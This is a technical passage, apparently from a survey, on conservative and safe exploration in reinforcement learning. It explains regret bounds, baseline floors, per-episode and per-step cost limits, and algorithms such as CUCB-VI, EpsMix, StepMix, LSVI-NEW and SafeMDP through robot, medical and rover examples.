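1. The learner computes an optimistic policy from its data, using an ordinary algorithm for unconstrained problems (UCB-VI).
2. It computes a lower bound on that policy's return. To do so, it works backwards from the last step, subtracting an error allowance from every estimated reward instead of adding one.
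3. It adds this bound to the lower bounds of all earlier exploratory episodes, and adds R₀ for every earlier baseline episode.
4. It compares the sum with the floor, (1 − α) · k · R₀.
5. If the sum is at least as high as the floor, it plays the optimistic policy. Otherwise, it plays the baseline.

If every lower bound is valid, the true total is at least the sum in step 3, so an exploratory episode cannot violate the condition. A baseline episode cannot violate it either, because it adds R₀ to the total and only (1 − α)R₀ to the floor.

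For each episode, CUCB-VI keeps the lower bound on return that it computed when it played the policy. An episode with a bound of 0 therefore always counts as 0, even if later data show that its policy earns 0.7. Wu and colleagues instead recompute the bounds for all past plays in every round, so that episode's bound can rise.

The test uses R₀, which a company may know from past records. If R₀ is unknown, the learner can use an upper estimate of it for the floor and a lower estimate for the returns of past baseline episodes. For bandits, Wu and colleagues show that learning R₀ this way barely changes the regret bound, raising a constant in one term from 6 to 7.

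### Why the learner stops needing the baseline

Exploratory episodes use up credit at first, but they start to add to it once the learner finds policies better than the baseline. Let G = R(π⋆) − R₀ be the reward gap. Suppose that after n exploratory episodes, their lower bounds add up to at least n · R(π⋆) − M√n. The term M√n covers both the regret of the exploratory policies and the error in their lower bounds. The floor for these n episodes is n(1 − α)R₀, so they fall short of it by at most

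M√n − n(G + αR₀).

The square root grows faster at first, but the linear term overtakes it. The shortfall peaks at M²/(4(G + αR₀)). Since each baseline episode saves αR₀, the learner needs about

M² / (4αR₀(G + αR₀))

baseline episodes in total, however long the run. If M = 5, R(π⋆) = 0.8, R₀ = 0.6 and α = 0.1, the shortfall peaks at 24 after about 92 exploratory episodes. By about 370 exploratory episodes it has disappeared. The table shows how the result depends on α and the baseline.

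| Baseline's return | α | Baseline episodes | Reward lost in them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | about 400 | 80 |
| 0.6 | 0.01 | about 5,100 | 1,010 |
| 0.79 | 0.1 | about 890 | 9 |

With a nearly optimal baseline, it takes more episodes to build up enough credit, because new policies cannot achieve a much higher return. But these episodes lose little return. In every row the loss is fixed, while the allowance for exploratory episodes, M√n, grows to 5,000 over a million episodes.

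Under a cost limit, the slack also affects the part of the regret that grows with √K, because the best policy may lie exactly on the limit. With a floor on return, the best policy is above the floor by G + αR₀, so caution adds no further regret once the estimation error is smaller than that.

For CUCB-VI, the number of baseline episodes is at most of order

H⁵S²A / (αR₀(G + αR₀)),

leaving out logarithmic factors and assuming that every episode starts in the same state. The regret is at most that of UCB-VI plus G times this number. (The theorem as printed omits the factor G, but its proof includes it.)

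Suppose the delivery robot has no collision limit but must keep 90% of the corridor's earnings. Then R₀ = 4, π⋆ always takes the lobby and earns 8, and αR₀(G + αR₀) = 0.4 × 4.4 = 1.76. For a run of a million rounds with δ = 0.05, the formula gives 45 million baseline rounds without constants and logarithms, and more than a trillion with them. The bound therefore proves that baseline episodes eventually become rare, but we cannot use it to predict when they do in a run of realistic length.

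### Turning any learner into a conservative one

In *A Reduction-Based Framework for Conservative Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2021) apply the argument about the peak shortfall to any learning algorithm whose regret is at most of order M√n after n episodes. They call the peak shortfall the algorithm's budget. The algorithm becomes conservative if it first plays the baseline until its surplus over the required return equals this budget.

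If the reward gap G is known, the method needs no test before each episode. The learner calculates the budget, plays the baseline until it has saved that much reward, and then uses the unconstrained algorithm for the remaining episodes. In the example with M = 5 and R₀ = 0.6, this takes about 400 baseline episodes, or 1,600 with the published formula, which uses a looser bound on the peak. Wu and colleagues had analysed a similar method, BudgetFirst, that saves enough to cover the largest possible regret over the whole run. For a million episodes, that would be 5,000 units of reward, or about 83,000 baseline episodes. Most of that saving is unnecessary, because the better policies later in the run earn enough reward to meet the constraint without it.

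This version never checks whether its credit is sufficient, so if M is too small, the learner can break the condition undetected. The bound M√n also has to hold from the first episode, because the shortfall peaks early. An algorithm with a large additional loss at the start needs more credit than the formula gives.

When G is unknown, Yang and colleagues use a test like that of Garcelon and colleagues, with lower bounds from the designer's chosen algorithm. These bounds add estimation error. If that error is as large as the regret, M doubles and the number of baseline episodes quadruples, but the regret bound keeps the same order.

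The same reasoning gives a lower bound on regret. The exploratory episodes of a conservative learner, taken on their own, are the work of an unconstrained learner. In many problems, researchers have already proved that any such learner loses at least order m√n in some environment, for a known m. Its shortfall must then reach the order of m²/(G + αR₀), and only baseline episodes can supply that credit. Each of them loses G, so the regret is at least of order

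m√K or m²G / (αR₀(G + αR₀)),

whichever is larger. No cleverer use of the baseline can remove the second term in the worst case.

The table lists m² for the lower bounds and M² for the algorithms, omitting constants and logarithms. The square root of each entry multiplies √K in the regret, and the entry itself multiplies G/(αR₀(G + αR₀)).

| Problem | Lower bound (m²) | Algorithm (M²) |
| --- | --- | --- |
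| Bandit with A actions | A | A |
| Linear bandit with d features | d² | d² |
| Episodes of H steps with S states | H³SA | H³SA |
| Episodes of H steps with d features | d²H³ | d³H⁴ |

The bounds match in the first three rows. For a finite number of states, the fixed term is smaller than CUCB-VI's by a factor of SH², which is 2,000 for the robot. The robot's 45 million baseline rounds fall to about 23,000, again ignoring constants. The reduction is so large because tighter estimates make M smaller, and the fixed term contains M².

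Wu and colleagues had already proved a lower bound of order A/(αR₀) for bandits. Yang and colleagues point out that the proof covers only cases where G is at least nine times αR₀. Their bound also covers better baselines, for which being conservative sacrifices less return.

The proof by Wu and colleagues uses the floor only in the final round, so enforcing it throughout the run worsens the best possible worst-case regret by at most a constant or logarithmic factor. In their simulations, though, an algorithm constrained only at the end had an advantage, because it could explore early and make up the losses later. If rewards may change arbitrarily over time, the fixed term in their regret bound grows like 1/(αR₀)² instead of 1/(αR₀), and they leave open whether a better algorithm could avoid this.

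A learner that tests each proposed policy against the floor needs a lower bound on the return of a policy it may never have played. CUCB-VI computes this bound from an estimated model of the environment. Garcelon and colleagues asked whether a model-free learner, which improves its policy without estimating transition probabilities, could also be conservative. *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2023) gives what it describes as the first regret bound for such a learner, which evaluates a new policy by reweighting data from earlier policies.

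### When the environment never resets

A shop cannot reset its stock to the same level each month. If an experiment leaves its shelves empty, going back to the usual ordering policy may not restore normal earnings at once. Garcelon and colleagues study this setting, in which learning continues without resets, using a second algorithm, CUCRL2, and measure performance by average reward per step.

Garcelon and colleagues require the sequence of policies the learner actually played to have an expected total reward of at least 1 − α times what the baseline would have earned from the same start. Comparing the policies' long-run averages with the baseline's would be the obvious condition, but a policy's long-run average can differ greatly from what it earns in a short time from a bad starting state. The condition could also average over everything the learner might have done in other runs, but the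 learner observes only one run and cannot estimate that average reliably.

To check this condition, CUCRL2 uses each policy's gain and span. The gain g is the policy's long-run average reward per step. The span is the largest difference the starting state can make to the policy's total reward. Over t steps, the policy's expected total is between tg − span and tg + span. In the paper's inventory problem, the baseline has a gain of 0.565 and a span of 0.651, so its expected total over 1,000 steps is between about 564.3 and 565.7, whatever the initial stock.

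The learner divides the run into stretches and plays one policy in each. For every past exploratory stretch, it calculates a gain and a span under the least favourable rewards and transitions that the data allow. Multiplying the gain by the number of steps and subtracting the span gives a lower bound on the policy's expected earnings. For the baseline's hypothetical earnings, the learner adds the span instead. It doesn't know how long the next stretch will last, since that depends on which states it visits, but a stopping rule makes each stretch at most one step longer than the previous one. When testing a proposed policy that might earn less than the floor, the learner assumes this maximum length.

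These deductions add up, because the number of stretches can grow like √T over T steps. They are one reason why the bound on the number of baseline steps also grows like √T, instead of only logarithmically. The extra regret contains a term of order

(g⋆ − g₀) · (D + Υ) · √(SAT) / (αg₀),

where g⋆ and g₀ are the gains of the best policy and the baseline. D is the longest expected travel time between two states if the learner picks the fastest policy for each trip, and Υ is the longest if it picks the slowest. The total regret still grows like √T, as for the unconstrained algorithm UCRL2, but here a smaller α makes the growing part larger.

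The theorem holds only if Υ is finite, meaning that every policy eventually reaches every state. This excludes many ordinary problems, such as stocking a shop, where a policy that never orders anything never refills the shelves. Garcelon and colleagues leave open whether a conservative learner can do without this assumption.

### What happens in simulation

Garcelon and colleagues tested CUCRL2 on an inventory problem of this kind, with room for six items and random demand. The baseline, a simple restocking rule, had a gain of 0.565, compared with 0.603 for the best policy. They averaged the results over 100 runs of 70,000 steps each. CUCRL2 followed the baseline at first, then mixed in exploratory policies, and finally behaved like UCRL2. It made this transition sooner when α was larger. In the first 15,000 steps, CUCRL2 never broke the condition for any α they tried, while UCRL2 broke it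 often, especially when α was small.

A harder test, with 121 states and four actions, was to maintain a machine with several components. The baseline replaced components at a fixed level of wear but took a random action 30% of the time. Its gain was 0.82, against a best possible 0.89, and α was only 0.001. CUCRL2 never broke the condition. UCRL2 learned faster, but it was below the floor for 53% of the first 140,000 steps and caused several complete breakdowns.

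These results are encouraging for the method, but they do not test the theorem directly. The inventory problem has no finite Υ, because the shop can choose never to order. In that experiment the learner also re-evaluated its past policies with new data, which improves its estimate of the credit but invalidates the regret proof. Both experiments used simplified confidence intervals.

For fixed-length episodes, the test used a 3 × 4 grid with a goal and a pit. Reaching the goal earned 10 points, falling into the pit lost 20, and any other step lost 2. The baseline walked around the pit, and α was 0.05. Unconstrained UCB-VI was below the floor 83% of the time in the first 300 of 3,000 episodes.

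The grid also shows that a percentage floor depends on which reward counts as zero. Garcelon and colleagues rescaled the rewards to lie between 0 and 1. If −20 becomes 0 and 10 becomes 1, an ordinary step is worth 0.6, and ten such steps are worth 6. Five percent of that is 0.3, or 9 points on the original scale, which is nearly the whole reward for reaching the goal. Anyone setting α therefore has to check what the percentage means in the original units.

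*Conservative Dueling Bandits* (2026) measures how much the condition reduces performance when the learner offers two items per round and sees only which one the user prefers. It compares two unconstrained algorithms with conservative versions of each. Performance relative to the baseline is the total value of the better item in each pair, divided by the total value of the baseline's items.

| Algorithm | Lowest performance relative to the baseline | Regret relative to the unconstrained version | Regret of always playing the baseline, on the same scale |
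| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conservative MaxInP | 0.991 | 1.39 | about 4.9 |
| Conservative BT-IGW | 1.014 | 2.69 | about 6.6 |

Unconstrained BT-IGW started at 0.862 on average and stayed below the floor for about 190 rounds. Its conservative version had no violations in any tested setting, but its regret was 2.69 times as high, so the condition can add substantial regret over a short run even if the added regret eventually stops growing. The researchers tuned the width of the confidence bounds in separate simulations, choosing the setting with the lowest regret that still met the condition. A company deploying such a learner for the first time could not tune it this way without a realistic simulator.

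## Keeping every episode's return above the floor

The cumulative condition allows a learner to run very poor episodes once its total return is far enough above the floor. Suppose each episode is one patient's treatment, with a return of 1 if the patient recovers and 0 otherwise. The usual treatment cures 60% of patients, and the floor is 54%. After a long successful period, the learner could give thousands of patients in a row a treatment that cures nobody without violating the condition.

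Li, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints*, apply the floor to each episode separately:

P( R(πₖ) ≥ F for every k = 1, …, K ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The floor F is 0.54 in the numerical example, and the baseline's expected return R₀ exceeds it by the slack ξ = R₀ − F, or 0.06. Each policy's own expected return must be above the floor, so high returns from earlier policies cannot make up for a low one. The paper's example is a robot learning to walk, which can be damaged in one attempt even if its total return over many attempts is good.

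Both the per-round and the cumulative constraint remain in use. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) requires the expected reward in every round to be at least 1 − α times the baseline's, whereas *Conservative Dueling Bandits* applies its constraint to the running total. The second paper's reported performance relative to the baseline is therefore cumulative, and single rounds may have been much worse.

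### Choosing at random for a whole episode

The simpler of the two algorithms by Li and colleagues, EpsMix, replaces saved credit with a coin flip. Before each episode, the learner computes an optimistic policy π̄ from its data, as an unconstrained learner would. It also computes a lower bound L on the return of π̄ and on that of the baseline π⁰. It then has three options:

1. If L(π̄) is at least F, it plays π̄.
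2. If only L(π⁰) is at least F, it plays π̄ with probability γ and the baseline otherwise, for the whole episode.
3. If neither bound reaches F, it plays the baseline, which also provides the data to raise L(π⁰).

The probability in the second case is

γ = (L(π⁰) − F) / (L(π⁰) − L(π̄)),

which makes the mixture's lower bound exactly F. Suppose the learner has enough data to put the usual treatment's return at 0.6, but π̄ may return 0. Then γ = 0.06/0.6 = 0.1, and the mixture returns at least 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. Once the data show that π̄ returns at least 0.3, γ rises to 0.2.

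This is the mixing rule of Zuo and Stradi with return in place of cost. Unlike their learner, EpsMix cannot randomize between policies from the first episode, because it receives F but not R₀. It has to play the baseline until L(π⁰) reaches F. If the designer wants a floor of 90% of the baseline's return, setting F still requires knowing that return or an upper bound on it.

### Switching partway through an episode

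StepMix, the second algorithm, considers H + 1 candidate policies. Each follows the baseline for a different number of steps, then the optimistic policy for the rest of the episode. The learner computes a lower bound on each candidate's return and finds the candidate with the fewest baseline steps whose bound still meets the floor. It then mixes that candidate with the one that has one fewer baseline step.

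For a treatment with three steps, the lower bounds might be as follows:

| Baseline steps before switching | Lower bound on return |
| --- | --- |
| 3 (the baseline itself) | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 (the optimistic policy) | 0.30 |

With a floor of 0.54, the candidate with two baseline steps passes and the candidate with one fails. The learner picks the failing candidate with probability (0.57 − 0.54)/(0.57 − 0.50), or 43%. Because the two candidates differ only at step 2, the learner follows the baseline at step 1, chooses randomly between the baseline's action and the optimistic one at step 2, and follows the optimistic policy at step 3.

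StepMix averages action probabilities, which was unsafe in the junction example because the two policies reached the junction at different rates. StepMix avoids this problem because its two candidate policies differ at only one step and behave identically before it, so they reach that step with the same distribution over states. Averaging their action probabilities there is equivalent to choosing between the two policies with a weighted coin flip, so the mixture's expected return is exactly the weighted average of theirs. This holds in the real environment even though the learner doesn't know the transition probabilities.

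EpsMix would handle the same situation differently. It would play the optimistic policy for a whole episode with probability 0.06/0.30, or 20%.

| | Optimistic action at step 1 | At step 2 | At step 3 | Lower bound after the worse draw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| StepMix | never | 43% | always | 0.50 |
| EpsMix | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0.30 |

At first, StepMix collects a lot of data about the end of the episode but none about what follows an unfamiliar first action. As these data raise its lower bounds on the return from switching to the optimistic policy earlier, it can make the switch earlier in the episode. EpsMix runs the optimistic policy for some complete episodes from the start of its mixing phase.

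### The person who meets the bad run

When γ = 0.1, EpsMix randomly gives about 100 of 1,000 patients the unfamiliar treatment. Before the draw, every patient has at least a 54% chance of recovery. After it, about 900 patients have a 60% chance, but the other 100 may have no chance, so the 54% guarantee no longer applies to them.

A learner that saves credit would also expose 100 patients in 1,000, since it needs nine ordinary episodes for each one that may return nothing. In the worst case, both learners cure 540 patients, where the usual treatment would have cured 600. With the per-episode floor, however, every patient faces the same risk, and the learner cannot give a long run of bad treatments to patients who happen to arrive after a successful period.

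Li and colleagues acknowledge that the policy EpsMix selects may have an expected return below the floor, and they call EpsMix less conservative than StepMix for that reason. But StepMix also chooses at random, though only at a single step. In the example, 43% of its patients receive a treatment whose lower bound is 0.50, which is better than 0.30 but still below the floor. StepMix's advantage can disappear if one wrong action ruins the whole episode, because neighbouring candidates may then have very different returns.

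To protect patients after the coin flip, the learner would have to play only policies that meet the floor on their own. If the possible treatments are unrelated, it could then never try one that might return 0, but it may still be able to explore if they are related. In a linear bandit, for example, a small change to the baseline's action changes the expected reward only slightly, so an unfamiliar action close to the baseline's can meet the floor without a coin flip.

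*Uniformly Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2021) instead limits the harm with an exploration budget for each episode. The learner follows an optimistic policy but overrides it when necessary to keep performance from falling below a conservative policy's by more than that budget. The conservative policy is re-estimated from all the data so far, so the standard can rise as the learner finds better treatments. The floor F stays fixed, so it would still allow an expected recovery rate of 54% after the learner had found a treatment that cures 80%. Xu and colleagues report good performance relative to the baseline for every patient in simulations of sepsis and HIV treatment.

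### How the lower bounds avoid a factor for the number of states

StepMix and EpsMix achieve a better growth rate than DOPE+ partly because they estimate returns more tightly. OptPess-LP allows for an error in each of the S next-state probabilities. But a policy's return depends on those probabilities only through the average future return, and the error in a single average doesn't grow with S.

The usual bound for an average applies only if the quantity being averaged doesn't depend on the data. The optimistic policy depends on the data, so its future returns do too. Li and colleagues therefore compare each candidate with a fixed policy that follows the baseline for the same number of steps and then acts optimally. The learner doesn't know this policy, but the policy's future returns don't depend on the data. The main error allowance for those returns depends on their variance and contains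 S only inside a logarithm. Further allowances for the difference between the fixed policy and the candidate shrink faster as data accumulate.

Because these variance-based bounds cannot be expressed in a linear program, StepMix works backwards through the episode to find one optimistic policy, then evaluates its H + 1 candidates one at a time.

### The regret bounds

Li and colleagues prove the same bound for both algorithms. With probability at least 1 − δ, no episode's expected return falls below the floor and the regret is at most of order

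√(H³SAK) + H³S²A + H³SA · G · (1/ξ² + S/ξ),

up to logarithmic factors, where G is again the reward gap between π⋆ and the baseline. The first term is the best possible growth rate even without a floor. The last term covers the episodes in which the learner plays something other than the optimistic policy. There are at most about H³SA(1/ξ² + S/ξ) of them, however long the run. If F is zero, every policy passes and this term vanishes.

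Suppose the delivery robot has no collision limit but must earn at least 3.6 points in every round, which is 90% of the corridor's return. Its slack is 0.4, and the formula gives about 2.3 million rounds, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. Under the cumulative condition, the figure was about 23,000.

Li and colleagues say their fixed term matches the lower bound for the cumulative condition up to a constant. That lower bound contains 1/(ξ(ξ + G)) where theirs has 1/ξ² + S/ξ. Even without S/ξ, their term is larger by a factor of 1 + G/ξ, which is 11 for the robot. The two match only if the reward gap G is at most a constant multiple of the slack ξ, and S/ξ is no larger than 1/ξ².

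The stricter floor may not be responsible for this difference. If the learner knows R₀, the coin flip leads on average to

(1 − γ)/γ = (F − L(π̄))/ξ

baseline episodes for each exploratory one. A learner that saves credit needs the same number to cover the same possible shortfall. In the earlier example that required about 400 baseline episodes (M = 5, with returns of 0.8 for π⋆ and 0.6 for the baseline), the coin-flipping learner would also play the baseline about 400 times. The term 1/ξ² arises partly because StepMix and EpsMix have to measure the baseline's return, and distinguishing R₀ from F takes about 1/ξ² episodes. The proof is also cautious, since it ignores how much more π⋆ earns than the baseline.

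The published constants are very large, with about 9 × 10¹⁴ in front of 1/ξ². The error allowances are less extreme but still imply a long warm-up. In a run of a billion rounds with δ = 0.05, the robot would need about 120 million baseline rounds before its lower bound on the corridor's return reached 3.6, even if its position at each step were the same in every round.

### Why a return floor costs less than a cost limit

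A floor on return is a special case of a cost limit. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, the designer can define the step's cost as 1 minus its reward and set the cost limit to H − F. The baseline has the same slack, ξ, in both forms. OptPess-LP and DOPE+ can therefore enforce a per-episode floor, but their regret bounds contain √K/ξ, whereas StepMix's contains √K without the division by ξ.

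In this special case, the most rewarding policy is also the one with the lowest cost. As under the cumulative condition, its return is above the floor by G + ξ (4.4 points for the robot), so the learner can use it without mixing in the baseline once the estimation error is smaller than that margin. A collision limit conflicts with maximizing reward, and the robot's best permitted policy lies exactly on that limit, so a cautious learner continues to lose some reward.

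The √K/ρ lower bound for cost limits depends on this conflict between reward and cost. Its proof needs the most rewarding action to be one that may slightly exceed the limit. If cost is just missing reward, the most rewarding action also has the lowest cost, so the proof does not apply.

For the robot, the growing term in DOPE+'s bound would be about 110 times StepMix's, ignoring constants and logarithms. Treating the floor as a general cost limit contributes a factor of H/ξ = 25, and looser estimates of the transitions contribute the remaining √S, or about 4.5.

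Calling a constraint a floor does not by itself reduce the regret it adds. A news site that maximises clicks might require subscriptions to stay at or above 90% of their current level. If sensational headlines attract clicks but drive away subscribers, the best policy may push subscriptions down to exactly that level, and the slack factor reappears. Conversely, the best policy stays strictly below some cost limits. Zuo and Stradi cite sharper regret bounds for bandits whose best action has a known positive safety margin, but point out that this margin can be zero even when the baseline has slack.

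### Tests in small random environments

Li and colleagues tested both algorithms in an environment with five states, five actions, three steps per episode, and randomly drawn rewards and transition probabilities. No return could exceed 3, and the floor was 2.0 or 2.2. The baseline policy chose actions at random, with a moderate or strong preference for those with higher long-term value. They ran each algorithm ten times in each setting.

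StepMix and EpsMix stayed above the floor throughout and converged to the best policy, with EpsMix slightly faster. The unconstrained algorithm BPI-UCBVI also found the best policy but fell below the floor in early episodes. Raising the floor delayed StepMix and EpsMix, and a better baseline improved their performance throughout. Constructing these baselines requires knowing the true long-term value of every action under the best policy, which a designer would not know in practice.

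A second experiment compared StepMix and EpsMix with DOPE and OptPess-LP in an environment with four states, two actions and three steps, using the cost definition above. None of the four algorithms broke the constraint in ten runs. OptPess-LP never left the baseline, so its regret grew linearly. DOPE was the first to leave the baseline but had much higher regret than StepMix and EpsMix, which Li and colleagues attribute to less efficient exploration. DOPE's enlarged reward bonus probably contributes to this. The bonus compensates for cost estimates that exclude the best policy, but here the estimates soon stop excluding it, and the bonus then only prolongs exploration.

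These environments are too small to show how the algorithms would perform with many states or long episodes. Even in the first environment, the published error allowances would keep the learner on the baseline policy for well over 100,000 episodes.

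## Safety at every step from known safe actions and states

A limit on expected cost per episode works badly when a single action can do irreversible harm. Suppose the delivery robot discovers a ramp that may end at an open stairwell, and a fall would wreck the robot and has a cost of 1. The corridor has a cost of 0.1 per round and the threshold is 0.2, so the mixing rule lets the robot try the ramp with probability 0.1/0.9, or 11%. This keeps the expected cost of every round within the limit. But if the ramp does end at the stairwell, the robot has a 90% chance of falling within 20 rounds.

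*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Amani, Thrampoulidis and Yang, 2021) instead requires c_h(s, a) ≤ τ for every action the learner takes. Choosing at random between a baseline policy and a new one no longer helps, because the limit applies to whichever action is selected. The learner can try a new action only if it can infer from other actions or states that the new one is safe. It must also start with either a safe action in every state it might enter or a set of states in which it can safely remain, since a policy with a low average cost is not enough.

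This limit also applies to an average, so a cap of 0.001 falls per step would still allow about ten falls in 10,000 steps. For irreversible harm, the cost should therefore be a physical quantity, such as tilt or slope, that causes harm only above a known level. If the only randomness is in the sensor, keeping the true value below that level prevents the harm altogether.

### How a safe action certifies its neighbours

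Suppose the robot carries a tall load around a bend and tips over if it tilts by more than 10°. At crawling speed it tilts by 2°, and each extra metre per second adds g degrees. The value of g is unknown, but it is at most 40, so the robot can safely go (10 − 2)/40 = 0.2 m/s above crawling speed. Measuring the tilt there gives information about g, and once the data show that g is at most 16, the robot can go 0.5 m/s above crawling speed. If g is actually 8, the safe limit is 1 m/s above crawling speed.

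SLUCB-QVI, the algorithm of Amani and colleagues, works this way in any number of dimensions. It assumes that costs, rewards and transition probabilities are linear in d known features, and that the learner knows one safe action in each state and its cost. The learner splits the features of any other action into a multiple of the safe action's features and a perpendicular remainder. It already knows what the first part costs, and it estimates the cost of the remainder by regression on past data. It accepts an action if

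known cost + estimated cost of the remainder + error allowance ≤ τ.

The safe action has no remainder, so it always passes. For other actions, the allowance is larger when the remainder points in a direction that the data cover poorly.

The speed calculation is the mixing rule in another form. If w is the highest tilt consistent with the data at the best safe speed, the robot can use a fraction ξ/(w − c₀) of the extra speed. When the bound on g is 16, this fraction is 8/(18 − 2), or one half. The robot therefore drives at half the extra speed every time, whereas a learner with an episode limit would drive at full speed half the time.

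This only works if the intermediate speeds exist. Amani and colleagues assume that the features are star-convex around the safe action, meaning that every point on the line between the safe action and any other action is also available. Suppose the robot can only crawl or add 0.8 m/s. The faster option tilts it by 8.4°, which is safe, but at first the robot has to allow for a tilt of 34°. Crawling provides no information about g, so the robot crawls forever. A second algorithm, RSLUCB-QVI, avoids the assumption by choosing actions at random and limiting only the expected cost at each step. But the robot could then tip over, because the selected action can exceed the limit.

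As in OptPess-LP, the slack enters the regret through an enlarged reward bonus. Amani and colleagues multiply the ordinary bonus by

κ = 1 + 2H/(τ − c₀),

and prove regret of order κ√(d³H⁴K), up to logarithmic factors. Apart from κ, this is the bound for the corresponding unconstrained algorithm. The slack in κ is the smallest in any state at any step. If 40° counts as a cost of 1, the robot's slack of 8° is 0.2, and κ is 101 for a ten-step round. A single sloping bend where the robot already tilts by 8° at a crawl would raise κ to 401, even if the robot hardly ever went there.

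A learner that doesn't know the costs of its safe actions can measure them first. This takes between 16 log K/ξ² and 64 log K/ξ² plays for each state and step, where K is the number of rounds and ξ is the slack. With 1,000 rounds and a slack of 0.2, that is between about 2,800 and 11,000 plays, more than the whole run allows.

In simulations with three-step episodes, SLUCB-QVI had no violations in 10,000 episodes, averaged over 20 runs. An unconstrained learner penalized for cost did violate the limit, and raising the penalty reduced both its violations and its reward. However, Amani and colleagues tuned the width of the confidence set, so the simulations do not test the guarantee with its theoretical width.

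### An error in the regret proof

*Provably Efficient RL for Linear MDPs under Instantaneous Safety Constraints* (Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) identifies a mistake in the regret analysis. The proof relies on a result for unconstrained problems, where a small change in the estimates changes the value of the best action only slightly. Under a constraint, a small change in the cost estimate can remove an action from the estimated safe set, and the value may then drop sharply. The mistake does not affect the safety guarantee, which depends only on the cost estimates.

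The proof can be repaired using star-convexity. If the robot has to rule out a speed, it can still choose a slightly lower one that earns almost as much reward. The corrected bound has an extra factor of √log(1/τ), where τ is the slack that remains after the costs are shifted so that the safe action has zero cost.

Roknilamouki and colleagues also give an algorithm for sets of actions with gaps between them, such as those of a car at a junction that can either drive slowly and let the traffic pass or accelerate hard to merge ahead of it. The learner begins with random actions very close to the safe one. Because cost is linear, it can use these small variations to estimate the cost of distant actions too. A robot that could add anything up to 0.1 m/s, or exactly 0.8 m/s, could estimate g at the low speeds and then jump to the high one. The method requires available actions in every direction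 around the safe one and no gaps just below the limit. In a driving simulation, the car never left its lane, and with 2,000 initial episodes of random actions near the safe one, the algorithm's regret grew more slowly than the number of episodes.

### When a safe action leads to an unsafe state

If every state has a safe action, the learner can check each step separately. This approach fails when some states have none, as in the example of the harmless door that opens only onto the lobby.

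Shi, Liang and Shroff (2023), in *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints*, handle such traps by working backwards through the episode. The cost of a step may depend on the next state as well as on the current state and action. Before each episode, their algorithm, LSVI-NEW, does the following:

1. It finds the states that are safe at the last step, according to cautious cost estimates.
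2. At the step before, it accepts an action only if the cautious cost is within the limit for every possible next state, and all those states are in the safe set for the following step.
3. It marks a state as safe if it has at least one accepted action.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 back to the start of the episode.

With a per-step limit of 0.02, the algorithm accepts no action in the lobby, so it rejects going through the door. It then rejects any action that might take the robot to a place where that door is the only way to continue.

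The learner starts with a seed, which consists of a safe policy, all the states it could reach, and the cost at each step. The learner must also know which next states each action could produce, though not how likely they are. Shi and colleagues explain that safe learning with sublinear regret requires this knowledge of next states. If the learner wrongly believes that an action might lead to an unsafe state, it never tries the action, which may be the best one. If it overlooks an unsafe state that the action can lead to, it may enter that state.

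Uncertainty about later steps can also keep the learner from using an action that it knows is harmless in itself. The robot cannot take a promising first turn until it has certified every place the turn might lead. LSVI-NEW therefore adds reward bonuses for uncertainty about the next state, later steps, and the first step of the episode.

Its regret is at most of order dH³√(dK)/Δ, up to logarithmic factors, where

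Δ = limit − highest cost in the seed − possible variation between next states.

The last quantity bounds how much the cost of one action can vary with the state it leads to. If the limit is 10°, the crawling tilt is 2° and the variation is 3°, the slack falls from 8° to 5° and the bound rises by 60%. If the variation reached 8°, the bound would no longer apply.

Shi and colleagues prove that no safe algorithm can guarantee regret below the order of dH√K or H/Δ², whichever is larger. They conclude that the regret bound must depend on the slack Δ, but, as in the lower bound for bandits, Δ appears only in the term that does not grow with K.

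The upper bound also needs star-convexity and a smoothness condition, which requires nearby safe actions to have similar rewards and lead to similar later states. Without smoothness, a learner could choose actions very close to the best safe ones and still lose a lot of reward in every episode.

### Expanding a set of safe places

A rover exploring Mars may have no reward to maximise, only ground to survey without getting damaged or stuck. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, give the learner a map of possible moves and a few places that it knows to be safe. Each move leads to one known place, but the learner doesn't know which of the other places are safe. The learner, SafeMDP, adds a place to its safe set only if

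- the data predict that it is safe,
- the learner can get there in one move from the current set, and
- the learner can return to the current set through places that it also predicts to be safe.

A row of five one-metre cells shows why all three conditions matter. As in the paper's experiment, the rover can drive downhill but must not climb more than 0.47 m from one cell to the next, a slope of 25°, so safety depends on the move. At the start, cells 1 and 2 are known to be safe, and the rover's height estimates are accurate.

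| Cell | Height | Safe move into it? | Safe way back? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.0 m | Yes | Yes | In the starting set |
| 2 | 0.3 m | Yes | Yes | In the starting set |
| 3 | 0.1 m | Yes, 0.2 m down | Yes, 0.2 m up | Added |
| 4 | −0.9 m | Yes, 1.0 m down | No, 1.0 m up | Left out |
| 5 | 0.0 m | No, 0.9 m up from cell 4 | No, only down into cell 4 | Left out |

Cell 4 is harmless to enter and to stand in, but both ways out are too steep. A rover that checked only its next move would drive in and be stuck permanently. Cell 5 is also harmless to stand in, but the only route to it goes through cell 4.

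The rover has to predict the climb back before it enters a cell. Suppose the rover estimates that cell 4 is only 0.4 m below cell 3, with an uncertainty of 0.2 m. The climb could then be as much as 0.6 m, so the rover has to stay out. If measurements from nearby cells reduce the uncertainty to 0.05 m, the climb is at most 0.45 m and the rover can enter.

Predictions about unvisited places require the safety value to change smoothly. Turchetta and colleagues use a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a value for each place, with an error range that widens with distance from the measurements. They also assume that the true value changes by at most L per unit of distance. Higher values are safer here, so a place s passes the prediction test if some place s′ in the safe set has

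lower bound at s′ − L × distance from s′ to s ≥ safety threshold.

If the lower bound at one place is 0.5, the threshold is 0.2 and L is 0.1 per metre, everything within three metres of that place counts as safe. A crack narrower than three metres would violate the smoothness assumption, and the rover could drive into it.

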